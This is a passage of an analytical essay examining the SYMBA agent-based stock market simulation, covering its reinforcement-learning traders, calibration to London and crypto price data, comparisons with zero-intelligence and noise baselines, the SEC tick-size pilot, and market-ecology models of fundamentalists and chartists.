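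The size of the agents' orders makes this situation more likely. SYMBA's agents can't choose to sell a tenth of a holding, or to keep some cash to buy more if the price falls, as a cautious investor might. After buying, an agent usually has little cash left to buy what others sell, and after selling, it has no shares to offer if buyers rush in.

The cash that buyers pay goes to the sellers, who may be slow to spend it. The filter's clock restarts with every transaction, so agents that sold yesterday are the least likely to be allowed to buy today. After a wave of selling, agents that have to wait therefore hold much of the market's cash, and a few remaining bids set the price. When many agents send the same order at once, the book can become so lopsided that hardly anything trades. The papers don't specify the price on a day without trades, although the state for zero volume implies that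 such days occur. Keeping the old price would be the obvious choice.

### How an agent learns from a trade

The agent evaluates a trade τ days later by comparing the value of its portfolio with what it would have been without the trade:

profit = quantity traded × (price now − price paid)

If an agent bought 100 shares at £100.50 and the price is now £103, the profit is £250. The quantity and price are those that cleared, which may differ from those in the order. For a sale, the quantity has to be negative, so an agent that sold 100 shares at £100.50 before the price fell to £95 is credited with the £550 it avoided losing. The papers don't state this sign convention, but without it a sale before a price fall would count as a loss.

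The reward formula leaves out broker's fees, interest and dividends, though all three affect an agent's wealth. Each transaction costs a fee of 0.1 per cent (0.01 per cent in the 2019 paper), cash earns 1 per cent a year, and shares pay a dividend of 2 per cent a year. An agent that buys £10,000 of shares and sells them half a year later pays about £20 in fees and receives £100 in dividends instead of £50 in interest. The agent therefore can't learn from its rewards that frequent trading is expensive or that shares pay more income than cash.

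These costs matter more for an agent's survival. Each agent has a drawdown limit, the largest loss it can suffer from its highest portfolio value of the year. If its loss exceeds the limit, the simulation declares it bankrupt and permanently removes it from trading. The 2024 paper sets the limits at 50 to 60 per cent in the main text but 40 to 50 per cent in the supplement. An agent with all its wealth in shares and a limit of 50 per cent goes bankrupt if the price more than halves from its peak, while an agent with only cash is safe. Lussange and colleagues report that about 23 per cent of agents went bankrupt in the baseline simulations. The simulation doesn't replace them, so the market shrinks over time. The papers don't say what happens to a bankrupt agent's shares. If they stay frozen in its account, many bankruptcies would leave fewer shares and less cash to trade.

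A trade earns a reward between −4 and +4, depending on how its profit ranks among the agent's earlier ones. The policy is updated in the same way as for forecasts, but the agent has far fewer trades than forecasts to learn from. An agent with a horizon of 63 days that buys again as soon as it has sold makes only about 45 purchases in a ten-year run, to fill a table of 972 entries. The hindsight correction, which reinforces whichever action would have been best τ days ago, happens every five days for this agent, or about 575 times, so most of the learning must come from it. The correction takes more guesswork for trades than for forecasts, because an order that the agent never sent might not have been filled. The papers don't explain how the program decides whether it would have been.

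Both kinds of learning put holding at a disadvantage. The agent updates its policy from experience only after a transaction, so a decision to hold earns no reward of its own. Learning from hindsight also favours trading, because the price has nearly always risen or fallen, so buying or selling would have been better than holding unless the agent lacked the cash or the shares. Holding should therefore become rarer as agents learn, and how long they wait probably depends more on the filter than on the policy.

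### The reward bands for trading

The agent sorts its past profits in ascending order, as it does its forecast errors, and the 2019 and 2024 papers both print the same reward bands for the two algorithms. The lowest 5 per cent of values earn +4 and the highest 5 per cent earn −4. This makes sense for errors, since smaller errors are better, but for profits it would give the highest reward to the worst losses and the lowest to the biggest gains.

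This is probably a copying error. Lussange and Gutkin seem to have made a similar slip, since they write that the trading policy favours actions with "lesser prediction error", a phrase that fits only the forecasting algorithm. The order in which *Stock price formation* lists its rewards doesn't show which profits earn which reward. It lists the trading rewards from −4 up to +4, which looks sensible, but it lists the forecasting rewards in the same order, which would be wrong.

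Good results from the simulation wouldn't rule out the error in the program. The hindsight correction doesn't use the bands. It always reinforces the action that would have worked best, and it happens much more often than rewards for real trades. An agent with reversed bands would therefore get frequent correct reinforcement and occasional wrong rewards, and could still learn a reasonable policy. Only the C++ code can show whether the program has the error. If the bands are reversed there too, experiments that increase the learning rate also make agents learn faster from the wrong rewards, and some of the resulting instability might come from the bug.

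### How a forecasting error spreads

Suppose the agent that values the share at £90 is right. If it gave past prices a weight of 0.4, it would forecast £95.20, and its trading algorithm would be in a "fall" state. With a weight of 0.8, it follows the recent trend and forecasts £100.40. Its trading algorithm is now probably in a "rise" state, which has different action probabilities. Suppose it then buys with a soft bid of £101.

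This could be the middle bid in the clearing example. Without it, the £102 bid would still trade with the £98 ask at £100, but the next bid, £99, would be too low for the £100 ask, so the price would be £100 instead of £100.50. One agent's forecasting error has moved the price by 0.5 per cent, further from the fundamental value.

All the other agents learn from the new price. An agent that forecast £101 for this day would have been off by 1 per cent at a price of £100, but is off by only 0.5 per cent at £100.50, so its forecast may earn a higher reward. Another agent that bought 80 shares at £99 one horizon ago has a profit of £120 instead of £80. The error makes both agents a little more likely to repeat what they did, and it raises the recent average that trend followers will use in their next forecasts.

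The agent that made the error gets its results τ days later. If the price has fallen to £95, its forecast was off by 5.7 per cent and it has lost £5.50 on the share. Both algorithms may then receive a low reward, provided that the trading bands are the right way round. The trading algorithm did nothing wrong, since it bought on a forecast of a rise, but it learns not to buy when the forecast is for a rise. Even inside a single agent, each algorithm changes while the other is learning. If the forecasting algorithm has meanwhile learned to rely less on trends, its next forecast of a rise may be a good one that the agent doesn't act on.

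The price may also rise, for example because other agents followed the same trend. At £104, the forecast of £100.40 is off by only 3.5 per cent and the purchase has made £3.50. The agent's policies can then shift towards trend-following and buying, although the share is still worth £90. The agent's valuation hasn't changed, but it now has less influence on the agent's trades because of what the policy has learned.

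## How closely the simulated market matches a real one

Lussange and colleagues compared the daily prices produced by the agents' orders with those of real London shares. The two look alike in several respects, but less so than the published descriptions suggest, and some of the resemblance would appear in almost any random series.

### Fitting the model to London share prices

Lussange and colleagues started with the daily closing prices and trading volumes of 4,313 shares on the London Stock Exchange from January 2007 to January 2018. They removed the artificial price jumps caused by share splits and kept only the 640 shares that traded throughout the period. They fitted the model to a random half of these, then compared it with the other half.

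Fitting meant choosing values for four settings:

- the number of agents, from 500 to 5,500
- the factor, between 1 and 3, that multiplies every agent's gesture
- the size of the jumps in the share's true fundamental value
- an adjustment to the agents' drawdown limits

In their 2024 paper, Lussange and colleagues ran 20 simulations for each of the 1,200 combinations in a grid of four settings (6 × 5 × 8 × 5). None of these settings concerns learning, since the modellers fixed the learning rates, reward bands and policy tables beforehand. A good fit therefore doesn't show that real traders learn in this way or at this speed.

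The published simulations use 500 agents, the smallest number in the search. Lussange and colleagues report that adding agents reduces short-term volatility, which is already too low with 500, so fewer agents might have fitted better.

They also give no formula for scoring a combination, and they judge the fit largely by comparing plotted curves. By contrast, *Deep Calibration of Multi-Agent Model for Simulating Real-World Stock Trading* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2023) fits a simulated market to the stream of orders on each trading day and reports a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic below 0.36. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 0 means that they are identical and 1 that they don't overlap. A score of 0.36 is far from perfect, but it lets other researchers compare models. The fitted settings also moved with outside measures such as consumer prices, whereas SYMBA has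 a single group of settings for eleven years that include a financial crisis.

Comparing the model with the unused half of the shares is an easy test. Lussange and colleagues note that the two halves have virtually identical statistics, so a model that matches one will match the other. Both halves also cover the same years on the same exchange. In 2024 they plotted real returns for separate two-year periods and found only modest differences, with slightly more large losses around the crises of 2008 and 2012. This suggests the fit doesn't depend much on the period, at least for the distribution of daily returns.

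### Which statistics match

Lussange and colleagues describe the match in daily returns as close, but say that the simulation is less reliable for extreme returns. Their summary table doesn't support the claim of a close match, because the standard deviation is 3.5 per cent for simulated returns and 0.5 per cent for real ones.

The table is probably wrong. It gives an average return of −0.48 per cent a day in the real data and −1.17 per cent in the simulation. Even the real figure would reduce a £100 share to about a hundredth of a penny by the end of the period. The real standard deviation is also too small to fit the volatility figures in the same paper. Lussange and colleagues may have calculated these numbers from the points of the plotted curves instead of from the returns themselves. The same mistake could explain their figures for runs of consecutive rising or falling days, which have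 a standard deviation of 10.3 days in the real data and 11.9 in the simulation. If rises and falls were as random as coin tosses, it would be about 2.4 days. For both statistics the plots are better evidence than the tables, and Lussange and colleagues report that the plotted runs match apart from a few very long rises.

The volatility figures, given here as percentages of the price, are more plausible:

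| Window | Average, real | Average, simulated | Standard deviation, real | Standard deviation, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Three months | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| One year | 13.1 | 13.5 | 11.7 | 7.9 |

The simulation's average volatility is about right over three months and a year, but too low over two weeks. In all three windows, volatility also varies about a third less than in the real data, so the model produces too few very turbulent periods. Lussange and colleagues attribute this to the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, which makes the real data unusual. Another likely cause is that the real data combine 640 different companies, some much steadier than others, while the simulation generates the same kind of company every time.

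The best numerical match is in the autocorrelation of returns, which measures whether past returns help to predict later ones. Lussange and colleagues correlate the returns in one window with those in the window immediately before it, and repeat this for every day. The correlations average close to zero in both markets, and their standard deviations are also similar. But that is also what pure noise would produce. If two windows of *n* days have nothing to do with each other, the correlation between them still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1):

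| Window | Real shares | SYMBA | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (10 days) | 0.310 | 0.316 | 0.333 |
| Three months (63 days) | 0.123 | 0.131 | 0.127 |
| One year | 0.061 | 0.060 | about 0.06 |

A series of random numbers would do about as well as SYMBA on this comparison, so the match can't distinguish prices set by learning traders from prices set by chance. It does rule out obvious price patterns at these distances, which a badly designed market could easily have produced and real traders would exploit.

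The test for clustering of turbulent days has a similar weakness. Lussange and colleagues calculate volatility over the last two weeks for each day, then correlate these figures between neighbouring two-week windows. The average correlation is −0.21 for real shares and −0.20 for SYMBA. These figures are close, but clustering should make volatility similar in neighbouring periods, so a negative correlation is odd and probably results from the calculation. As a turbulent day enters the volatility figures in the earlier window, it drops out of those in the later one, so one set tends to rise as the other falls, whatever the prices do. The usual test of whether large price changes follow large price changes would be more informative, but it isn't among the published comparisons.

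The simulation matches real trading volume less well. Correlations between volumes in neighbouring windows have more extreme values in the real data, which Lussange and colleagues attribute to seasonal and calendar effects. Real shares also have far more return correlations of exactly zero, perhaps because some small companies' shares go for days without a trade.

### Can a program tell the difference?

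In the 2019 paper, Lussange and colleagues ran a stricter test. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise whether a short series of daily returns came from a real share or from SYMBA. They gave it equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. The program received 787 measurements of each series. Some describe only which returns occurred, such as their average and spread, while others depend on the order of the returns.

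With only the first kind of measurement, the program's accuracy on series it was not trained on levelled off at no more than 70 per cent, even for long series. With all 787 measurements, it rose above 90 per cent. The simulation therefore produces fairly realistic returns but in an unrealistic order.

The most useful measurement was the partial autocorrelation at one day, which measures how strongly a day's return depends on the previous day's. The window comparisons in the last section miss this because they relate days that are two weeks, three months or a year apart. Lussange and colleagues also compared windows one to five days apart and found a close fit on average, but an average can match even when individual simulated series can still be told apart from real ones.

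They then tried to show the difference between the real and simulated series on a two-dimensional map, using the ten most useful measurements. Principal component analysis, which can only add and subtract weighted measurements, left the two largely mixed together. UMAP, which can bend and stretch the data, separated them much better. They built the UMAP map from 2,000 series with the correct labels, then applied it to another 2,000. They concluded that a neural network could probably learn to tell real from simulated series with high accuracy.

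They suggest using such a classifier to improve the model, by choosing settings that lower the classifier's accuracy. This would give the calibration the score it lacks, and a stricter test than a visual comparison. Neither the 2024 paper nor the cryptocurrency version reports a classifier test.

### The same model with cryptocurrencies

Lussange and colleagues later fitted SYMBA to 153 crypto assets that traded continuously on the Binance exchange from September 2018 to September 2022. They kept the two learning algorithms and changed the calendar to 365 trading days a year. They also replaced one of the four fitted settings, the size of jumps in fundamental value, with how accurately agents estimate that value. The search covered up to 480 combinations of settings, with 20 runs each, and again used half of the assets.

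The simulation matches the real distribution of daily returns well except at the extremes, and it also matches the correlations between trading volumes well. Its volatility is too low over every window. Lussange and colleagues attribute this gap to speculation during the pandemic and to the crypto bubble and crash of 2020 to 2022, neither of which the model includes.

The simulation produced fewer zero correlations than real London shares, but the crypto version produced more than the real crypto data. Lussange and colleagues cite the model's lack of trading within the day as a possible cause of both mismatches. It could contribute to both, but it doesn't help much to explain why the simulation has too few zeros in one market and too many in the other.

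The idea of fundamental value is also harder to defend for crypto assets, because many of them have none of the profits, assets or possible buyers that a company has. Lussange and colleagues acknowledge the debate and reply that investors often behave as if crypto assets had an underlying value. The model still fits fairly well, which may mean that it captures something common to all markets or that the statistics are easy to match. The comparison with pure noise makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

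### Would random traders do as well?

Economists knew long before SYMBA that traders without any intelligence could produce orderly markets. The best-known demonstration is Gode and Sunder's *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), in which computer traders made random bids and offers but could not trade at a loss. The market still achieved almost all the possible gains from trade, about as much as with human traders, because the auction rules match the buyers willing to pay the most with the sellers willing to accept the least.

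Similar findings followed for order books. In *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets* (2005), Farmer, Patelli and Zovko tested a model of randomly placed orders on data from the London Stock Exchange, which SYMBA also imitates. Using measurements of how often orders arrived for each share, the model explained 96 per cent of the variation in the gap between the best bid and the best offer, and 76 per cent in how fast prices wandered. Other models reproduce stylised facts with simple fixed rules. Cont and Bouchaud, for example, got frequent extreme returns by sorting traders into random groups whose members all place the same order.

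A realistic price series is therefore weak evidence that its traders learn. Lussange and colleagues object that the older models often needed added noise traders to imitate price formation, and still imitated it imperfectly. The criticism is fair, but SYMBA also relies on artificial features, including an invented fundamental value and a rule that makes agents sell when their horizon runs out.

Lussange and colleagues also compare learning agents with random ones. After 90 per cent of the simulated period, they select the most successful 10 per cent of SYMBA's agents and track their returns over the rest of the simulation, a little more than a year. They do the same in a market where everyone trades at random. Winners in the random market have only been lucky, so their success shouldn't last, while learners might keep winning. They plot the results of 20 simulations but don't state the size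 of the difference.

Lasting success wouldn't prove that learning was responsible either, because SYMBA's agents also differ in fixed traits, such as their horizons, gestures and errors in estimating fundamental value. An agent with a good estimate could outperform for ten years without learning much. More importantly, this experiment measures whether agents make money, while the claim in question is that learning makes prices more realistic.

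Gode and Sunder concluded that human motives and abilities have an effect on efficiency of "second-order magnitude at best". In their 2024 paper, Lussange and colleagues write that their own results contrast with this, because prices changed a great deal when they replaced up to 80 per cent of the learners with random traders. Both results can be true, because Gode and Sunder measured how much of the possible gain from trade a market achieves, not how much its prices fluctuate.

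The replacement experiment is still the best evidence that the agents' behaviour affects SYMBA's prices, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because the random traders also lack forecasts and estimates of fundamental value. A cleaner experiment would keep the forecasts and estimates but set the learning rate to zero, so that agents choose among the same forecasts and orders with fixed probabilities. The modellers would have to refit the four settings, because their current values suit the learning version. If the refitted market were as realistic as the original, learning would be unnecessary for the fit. Lussange and colleagues haven't published such a comparison.

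### What the model leaves out

The fundamental value is the most important invention in the model, because it may account for much of the realistic volatility. If its jumps (12.7 a year, of 5.9 per cent on average) are independent, they amount to annual fluctuations of about √12.7 × 5.9 = 21 per cent. A price that followed them exactly would have a one-year volatility of roughly 8 per cent on SYMBA's measure, against 13.5 per cent in the simulation. More than half of the simulated volatility could therefore come from a series that the modellers generate before anyone trades, with jumps sized to fit the data. Jumps are reasonable, since real companies do receive sudden news, but the volatility they cause shouldn't be attributed to the traders.

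Each SYMBA simulation has only one stock, so an agent that sells its shares can only hold cash. Real investors can sell one company's shares to buy another's, and losses on one stock can force them to sell others.

The agents can't borrow money or sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. These limits could make prices more or less stable. Without short selling, an agent that has no shares can't act on an estimate that the price is too high, so overvaluation may last longer. Without debt, agents never have to sell to repay lenders after prices fall, so the market avoids the forced sales that make many real crashes worse.

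A real share can fall 10 per cent and recover within a morning. A simulated market that clears once a day can't represent this, or the trading halts that many exchanges impose after a sharp fall.

Lussange and colleagues kept only the shares that traded for eleven years. This removed 85 per cent of the original list, including any company that collapsed or left the exchange. They acknowledge this survivorship bias, which probably makes the real data look calmer than the market was, especially during the crisis.

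These gaps most affect the model's conclusions about crashes. Lussange and colleagues don't compare the number of crashes with real data, so it's unclear whether one or two per simulation is too many or too few for a typical London share. They also report the weakest fit for extreme price changes. They reply that nearly all financial models share these limitations, which is largely true but doesn't make a result about crashes more reliable.

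### A prediction that real data can test

A model that only reproduces past statistics may fail to predict the effects of a rule change. SYMBA has produced one prediction about a rule change that researchers can compare with a real experiment. It concerns the tick, the smallest step by which a price can change.

Lussange and Gutkin ran the market with prices rounded to between zero and five decimal places. With zero decimals the tick is £1, or 1 per cent of the £100 starting price. Smaller ticks increased volatility, widened the spread and slightly raised trading volume. Runs of rising and falling days became longer, and the agents ended up poorer. The number of crashes didn't change. Volatility and the spread levelled off quickly as they added decimals, so most of the effect comes from moving away from very large ticks. Rounding may explain this, since a £1 tick can hide a 40p price change.

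Lussange and Gutkin say this agrees with the Tick Size Pilot, an experiment the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered on small companies' shares. In their account, the pilot tested smaller ticks and found wider spreads and more volatility.

The SEC ordered the exchanges to design a trial that would widen the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can move, according to NYSE's *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018). *Does the Tick Size Affect Stock Prices*, a staff paper for the SEC by Pachare and Rainer (2018), reports an increase from 1 cent to 5 cents for randomly chosen groups of stocks. The academic study *Subsidizing Liquidity with Wider Ticks* gives the same figures and puts the number of stocks at nearly 1,200.

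The results don't support the claimed agreement either. In the pilot data that NYSE published, larger ticks widened spreads for shares whose spreads had been below 5 cents. If the best bid for a share is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.01, for example, a 5-cent tick forces them further apart. Lussange and Gutkin expected this effect in their simulation, but it did not appear, which they called counter-intuitive.

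SYMBA and the real market agree somewhat on shares that few people trade. Larger ticks narrowed real spreads that had been above 10 cents, and they also narrow spreads in SYMBA. The comparison is loose because SYMBA's spread isn't the usual gap between the best bid and the best ask. *Rethinking Decimalization* (Blau and Whitby, 2018) found that larger ticks had no meaningful effect on trading volume in the pilot, while they have a mild effect in SYMBA. Pachare and Rainer found that announcing which shares would get larger ticks had no significant effect on their prices.

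Lussange and Gutkin also contradict themselves. They attribute the harm to smaller ticks in their abstract and results section, but to larger ticks in their conclusion, where they again cite the pilot as support. The pilot evidence fits the conclusion better, at least for shares with narrow spreads, but the simulations they report show harm from smaller ticks.

The mismatch doesn't prove that SYMBA is wrong about ticks in general. The pilot raised the tick on a $20 share from 0.05 to 0.25 per cent of its price, well short of the 1 per cent tick that made the biggest difference in the simulation. The pilot was also partly meant to raise the profits of market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell, so that they would trade more in small companies' shares. SYMBA has no market makers, so it can't show whether that would work.

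## The mix of fundamentalists and chartists that emerges

Two markets with the same company and the same news can behave very differently if one has more trend followers. Economists explained why in the 1990s, using models in which traders switch between ready-made forecasting rules. SYMBA's agents learn their own forecasts but can't switch as freely between fundamentalist and chartist strategies, which affects what its results show about which group wins.

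### How switching between rules produces bubbles

Brock and Hommes (1998), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, gave the standard account. In each period, traders divide their money between a safe asset that pays interest and a share that pays an uncertain dividend. They agree on the share's fundamental value but not on whether the price will be there next period. Each trader picks a forecasting rule from a short menu, and the rules that earned more last period attract more traders. With two rules, the share of traders on the better one is

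share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × gap))

where the gap is the difference between the two rules' profits, e is about 2.718, and *b* measures how sensitive traders are to profit. If the gap is 0.5, 62 per cent of traders use the better rule at *b* = 1 and 99 per cent at *b* = 10. At *b* = 0 they ignore profits and split evenly.

Hommes and Wagener (2008), in *Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance*, work through the simplest version. Fundamentalists expect the price to return to fundamental value, and pay 1 per period for the research behind that forecast. Trend followers pay nothing and expect the last deviation from fundamental value to become 1.2 times as large. Interest is 10 per cent per period. The price that balances buyers and sellers then gives

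new deviation = share of trend followers × 1.2 × last deviation / 1.1

so a deviation grows only if trend followers make up more than 1.1/1.2 of the market, or about 92 per cent.

That sounds like a lot, but it is easy to reach. When the price equals fundamental value, neither rule makes a trading profit, while fundamentalists still pay for research. Trend followers are therefore ahead by 1, and their share depends only on *b*:

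| *b* | Trend followers when the price equals fundamental value | What happens to a small deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | It dies out |
| 3 | 95% | It grows until the price settles above or below fundamental value |
| 3.6 | 97% | It grows into a bubble that bursts, and another follows |

The behaviour changes at *b* ≈ 2.4 and again at *b* ≈ 3.3. At still higher values the price moves chaotically.

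A bubble stops growing because betting against it becomes profitable. An overpriced share pays less in dividends than the same money would earn in interest, so its owners break even only if the gap between price and fundamental value grows by 10 per cent per period. Even if every trader followed trends, the gap would grow by only 9 per cent. Fundamentalists, who can sell short in this model, earn more as the gap widens. When their profits exceed the cost of research, traders switch to their rule and the price falls back, after which research again seems not worth its cost.

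Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, describes the same cycle in a market for farm goods, where producers can buy a perfect price forecast or use the last price as a free one. When most producers buy the forecast, the price settles down and they no longer have a reason to pay for it.

In the two-rule share market, small deviations from fundamental value grow into bubbles only if research is costly. If research were free, traders would split evenly between the rules at fundamental value, and a small deviation would shrink by almost half each period. But Hommes and Wagener describe a market with four free rules, one fundamentalist and three that extrapolate past deviations, in which the price still moves chaotically at high *b*. Fundamentalists lose money during bubbles and more than make it back in the crashes, so on average they grow richer while chartists grow poorer. Traders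 keep using the chartist rules because they choose by last period's profit, not by long-run wealth.

The model also has some support from real prices. Hommes and Wagener report that a two-rule version fitted to yearly S&P 500 data from 1871 to 2003 can account for the boom of the late 1990s. In their account, good news about internet companies started the rise and trend followers amplified it.

### SYMBA's best and worst agents

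To see which of SYMBA's agents succeed, Lussange and colleagues simulated a market of 500 agents and one stock 20 times, for 2,875 days each, and compared the most successful tenth of agents with the least successful tenth. At the end of the runs, the best agents tended to have a low reflexivity parameter ρ, which puts them at the fundamentalist end of the scale, and the worst tended to have a high one. The researchers show this as two curves and give no averages, so the size of the difference is unclear.

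They also don't define success for this comparison. In their imitation experiments, the best agent is the one with the most valuable portfolio. If they used that definition here too, the ranking partly reflects starting wealth, which varies widely between agents. That would make the link between ρ and success look weaker than it is, because the simulation draws ρ independently of starting wealth.

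Lussange and colleagues then measured how much the agents' policies differ. The distance between two agents, *m* and *n*, is the average difference between the entries in their policy tables:

*d* = (1 / *SA*) × Σ |*p*ₘ(*s*, *a*) − *p*ₙ(*s*, *a*)|

Here *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *p*ₘ(*s*, *a*) is the probability that agent *m* takes action *a* in state *s*, and the sum covers every pair of state and action. Two agents with identical tables have a distance of 0. The distance is largest when each agent always takes one particular action in each state and the two never choose the same one. For the forecasting algorithm, their probabilities then differ by 1 for two of the 27 actions in each state, so the maximum is 2/27, or 7.4 per cent. For the trading algorithm, which has nine actions, it is 2/9, or 22.2 per cent. Lussange and colleagues rescale the trading distances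 to plot both on one chart.

Over the simulated years, the most successful agents developed the most varied forecasting policies. The least successful agents were more similar to one another than to the rest of the market. The trading policies followed the same pattern, with wider gaps between the groups. Lussange and colleagues conclude that "there are more ways to succeed than to fail" and suggest that a variety of strategies and financial products may make real markets more stable.

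### What the agents learned and what they started with

Because ρ is fixed from the start, the curves for the best and worst agents show which starting values of ρ do well. Learning affects only α, the weight an agent chooses to put on past prices.

An agent's three options for α always average to its ρ. With ρ = 0.3, for example, they are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and with ρ = 0.8 they are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. An agent that chose at random would therefore have an average α equal to ρ, and the difference between an agent's actual average α and its ρ would measure how far learning had moved it. Lussange and colleagues don't report the weights that agents chose, so ρ can be misleading. Two agents with ρ = 0.5 would be at the same point on the published curves even if one had learned to use only fundamental value and the other only past prices.

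The limits on α also restrict the market as a whole. The average α across the population would be about 0.25 if every agent chose its lowest option and about 0.75 if every agent chose its highest, so SYMBA can't produce a market in which nearly everyone follows trends, as happens in Brock and Hommes's model. The modellers largely set the mix of fundamentalists and chartists, although it also changes as agents learn and as some gain wealth and others go bankrupt.

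*Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (2026) leaves more to learning by including agents that compare their past fundamentalist and chartist forecasts with the returns that followed, then adjust the weight on each according to its accuracy. The final weights therefore show more directly what the agents have learned.

### Why fundamentalists do well in SYMBA

SYMBA's agents get a good estimate of fundamental value for free. A typical jump in the true value is two and a half times as large as a typical error in the estimate. Suppose that a share's true value rises from £100 to £106. Most agents will immediately value it within a few pounds of £106, but the market price may take days to get there, because no agent can bid far above the current price. An agent that relies on its estimate can therefore buy earlier than one that relies on past prices, which learns of the change only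 when the price starts to rise.

This advantage doesn't come from the company's earnings, because SYMBA pays a dividend of 2 per cent of the market price, so a share that trades at twice its fundamental value also pays twice the dividend. In Brock and Hommes's model, by contrast, an overpriced share is a poor investment because its dividend is low compared with its price. Fundamental value matters in SYMBA only because agents trade on it. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a survey of definitions, similarly argues that when a model supplies fundamental value from outside, what the value means matters less than the fact that traders react to it.

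A SYMBA fundamentalist can therefore forecast well what the other agents will do. All 500 agents receive noisy copies of the same series, and their errors partly cancel out when they trade. An agent that weights its own copy heavily is predicting the price that the others' orders will help produce.

Lussange and colleagues link the result to the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect available information. They suggest that every agent can see past prices, while outside information is harder to obtain and so separates good traders from bad ones. But outside information is easy to obtain in SYMBA, since every agent receives an estimate every day. The agents differ in how accurate their estimates are and how much ρ lets them use those estimates.

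An experiment could test this explanation by making the estimates less accurate and checking whether the best agents still have a low ρ. The modellers already vary this accuracy when they fit the cryptocurrency version of SYMBA. If the advantage of a low ρ disappeared once the typical error was larger than the typical jump, the result would mainly show that good information is valuable, which is not surprising.

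### Are there really more ways to succeed?

The policy distance compares probabilities in a table, not forecasts or orders. This is a problem for agents with a low ρ, because many of their actions have almost the same effect. In the earlier example, an agent values a share at £90 and the three chartist rules forecast £97, £97.50 and £103. Its nine possible forecasts with this look-back length range from £96.72 to £103 if ρ = 0.98, but only from £90 to £90.52 if ρ = 0.02.

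Two extreme fundamentalists can therefore have very different policy tables and still make nearly identical forecasts. Their learning algorithms keep rewarding the closest forecast, even if it was better by only a few pence. For extreme chartists, the choice of rule changes the forecast by several pounds, and since they all learn from the same price history, they may settle on similar rules. The best agents lean towards fundamentalism, so some of the variety in their forecasting policies may have little effect on what they do. The same applies to a lesser extent to their trading policies, because the best agents' small gestures keep their soft, neutral and hard prices close together.

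The distance between agents also increases as they become more certain. Suppose one agent chooses between two actions with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and another with 40 and 60 per cent. Their probabilities differ by 20 points on each action. If each agent still prefers the same action but with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the difference is 80 points. Agents with high learning rates develop strong preferences sooner, so a group with more fast learners would look more diverse even if its members disagreed no more often.

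Bankruptcy might explain why the worst agents look alike. On average, about 23 per cent of agents are bankrupt, more than twice as many as are in the worst group. Lussange and colleagues don't say whether the worst group includes bankrupt agents. If it does, it could consist entirely of agents that have stopped trading. If those agents' tables also stopped changing, the agents would have had less time to become different from one another.

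A better test would put all agents in the same market situations and compare their forecasts and orders. The claim that there are "more ways to succeed than to fail" may hold up in that test, since the trading policies show a stronger pattern than the forecasting policies and overlapping forecasts don't directly affect the trading policies, but the published distances aren't enough to decide whether it's true.

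### Strategies as an ecology

SYMBA's results come from one mix of agents, with ρ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Research that treats a market as an ecology, with trading strategies as species and the money invested in each as its population size, suggests that a different mix could produce different winners. An early paper, *Market force, ecology and evolution*, showed that value investing makes a price rise more likely to be followed by a fall over short periods, while trend following makes another rise more likely. Combining the two can hide both patterns.

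*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates three strategies that trade one stock and a bond. Value investors buy when the price is below their estimate of fundamental value, which they calculate from dividends. Trend followers extrapolate the latest price change, and noise traders buy and sell mostly at random. The strategies don't learn, but each reinvests its profits, so successful ones grow.

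The strategies' profits depend strongly on how much money each one has. Value investors and trend followers both earn less as they grow, because they compete for the same opportunities. All three strategies earn the same return, about 2 per cent a year, when noise traders have 43 per cent of the money, value investors 34 per cent and trend followers 23 per cent. Scholl and colleagues calculated how a small change in this mix would affect each strategy. The table gives the change in a strategy's return, in percentage points, when the share of money in one strategy rises by one point:

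| Change in return of | More noise traders | More value investors | More trend followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Value investors | +0.27 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Trend followers | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.19 |

Near this balance, every strategy does worse when it grows and better when another grows, but these relationships change elsewhere. When value investors have 55 per cent of the money, for example, they lose when trend followers grow, while trend followers still gain when value investors grow, as predators gain from more prey.

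The success of SYMBA's fundamentalists may therefore depend on how many chartists they trade against. If many more agents had a low ρ, good estimates of fundamental value would be less of an advantage, and a few trend followers might do best. Lussange and colleagues could test this by changing the distribution from which they draw ρ.

Scholl and colleagues also show that it can take a long time to tell which trading strategies are better. They estimate the number of years needed as (*s*/Δ)², where Δ is the difference in the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) and *s* is the number of standard deviations of confidence required. Confirming an advantage of 0.1 over a market index with two standard deviations of confidence takes about 400 years. At the same confidence, the smallest advantage detectable in a ten-year SYMBA run is about 0.6, more than the Sharpe ratio of roughly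 0.5 that Scholl and colleagues give for the S&P 500. Many of the agents in the top tenth of a single run may therefore have been lucky. The tendency towards low ρ is more reliable, because it comes from about 1,000 top agents over 20 runs.

Later models in this line are closer to real markets or include more kinds of trader. *Towards Evology* (Vie, Scholl and Farmer, 2022) presents a version calibrated to American mutual funds. *FinEvo* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 20 types of trader, from fixed rules to neural networks and language models. Selection increases the population share of types that do better than average, innovation pulls the population towards a randomly drawn mix, and random shocks disturb both.

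In the full *FinEvo* model, the largest type made up 34 per cent of the population on average. This rose to 53 per cent without innovation and fell to 7 per cent without selection, so selection on its own tends to reduce variety. That doesn't necessarily contradict the variety among SYMBA's winners, because *FinEvo* tracks how many traders use each type of strategy, while SYMBA's policy distance compares individual tables. SYMBA's agents also can't adopt a more successful agent's ρ. The variety in *FinEvo* depends on an innovation term that the modellers added, so it doesn't show that markets stay diverse by themselves.

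### What the mix means for stability

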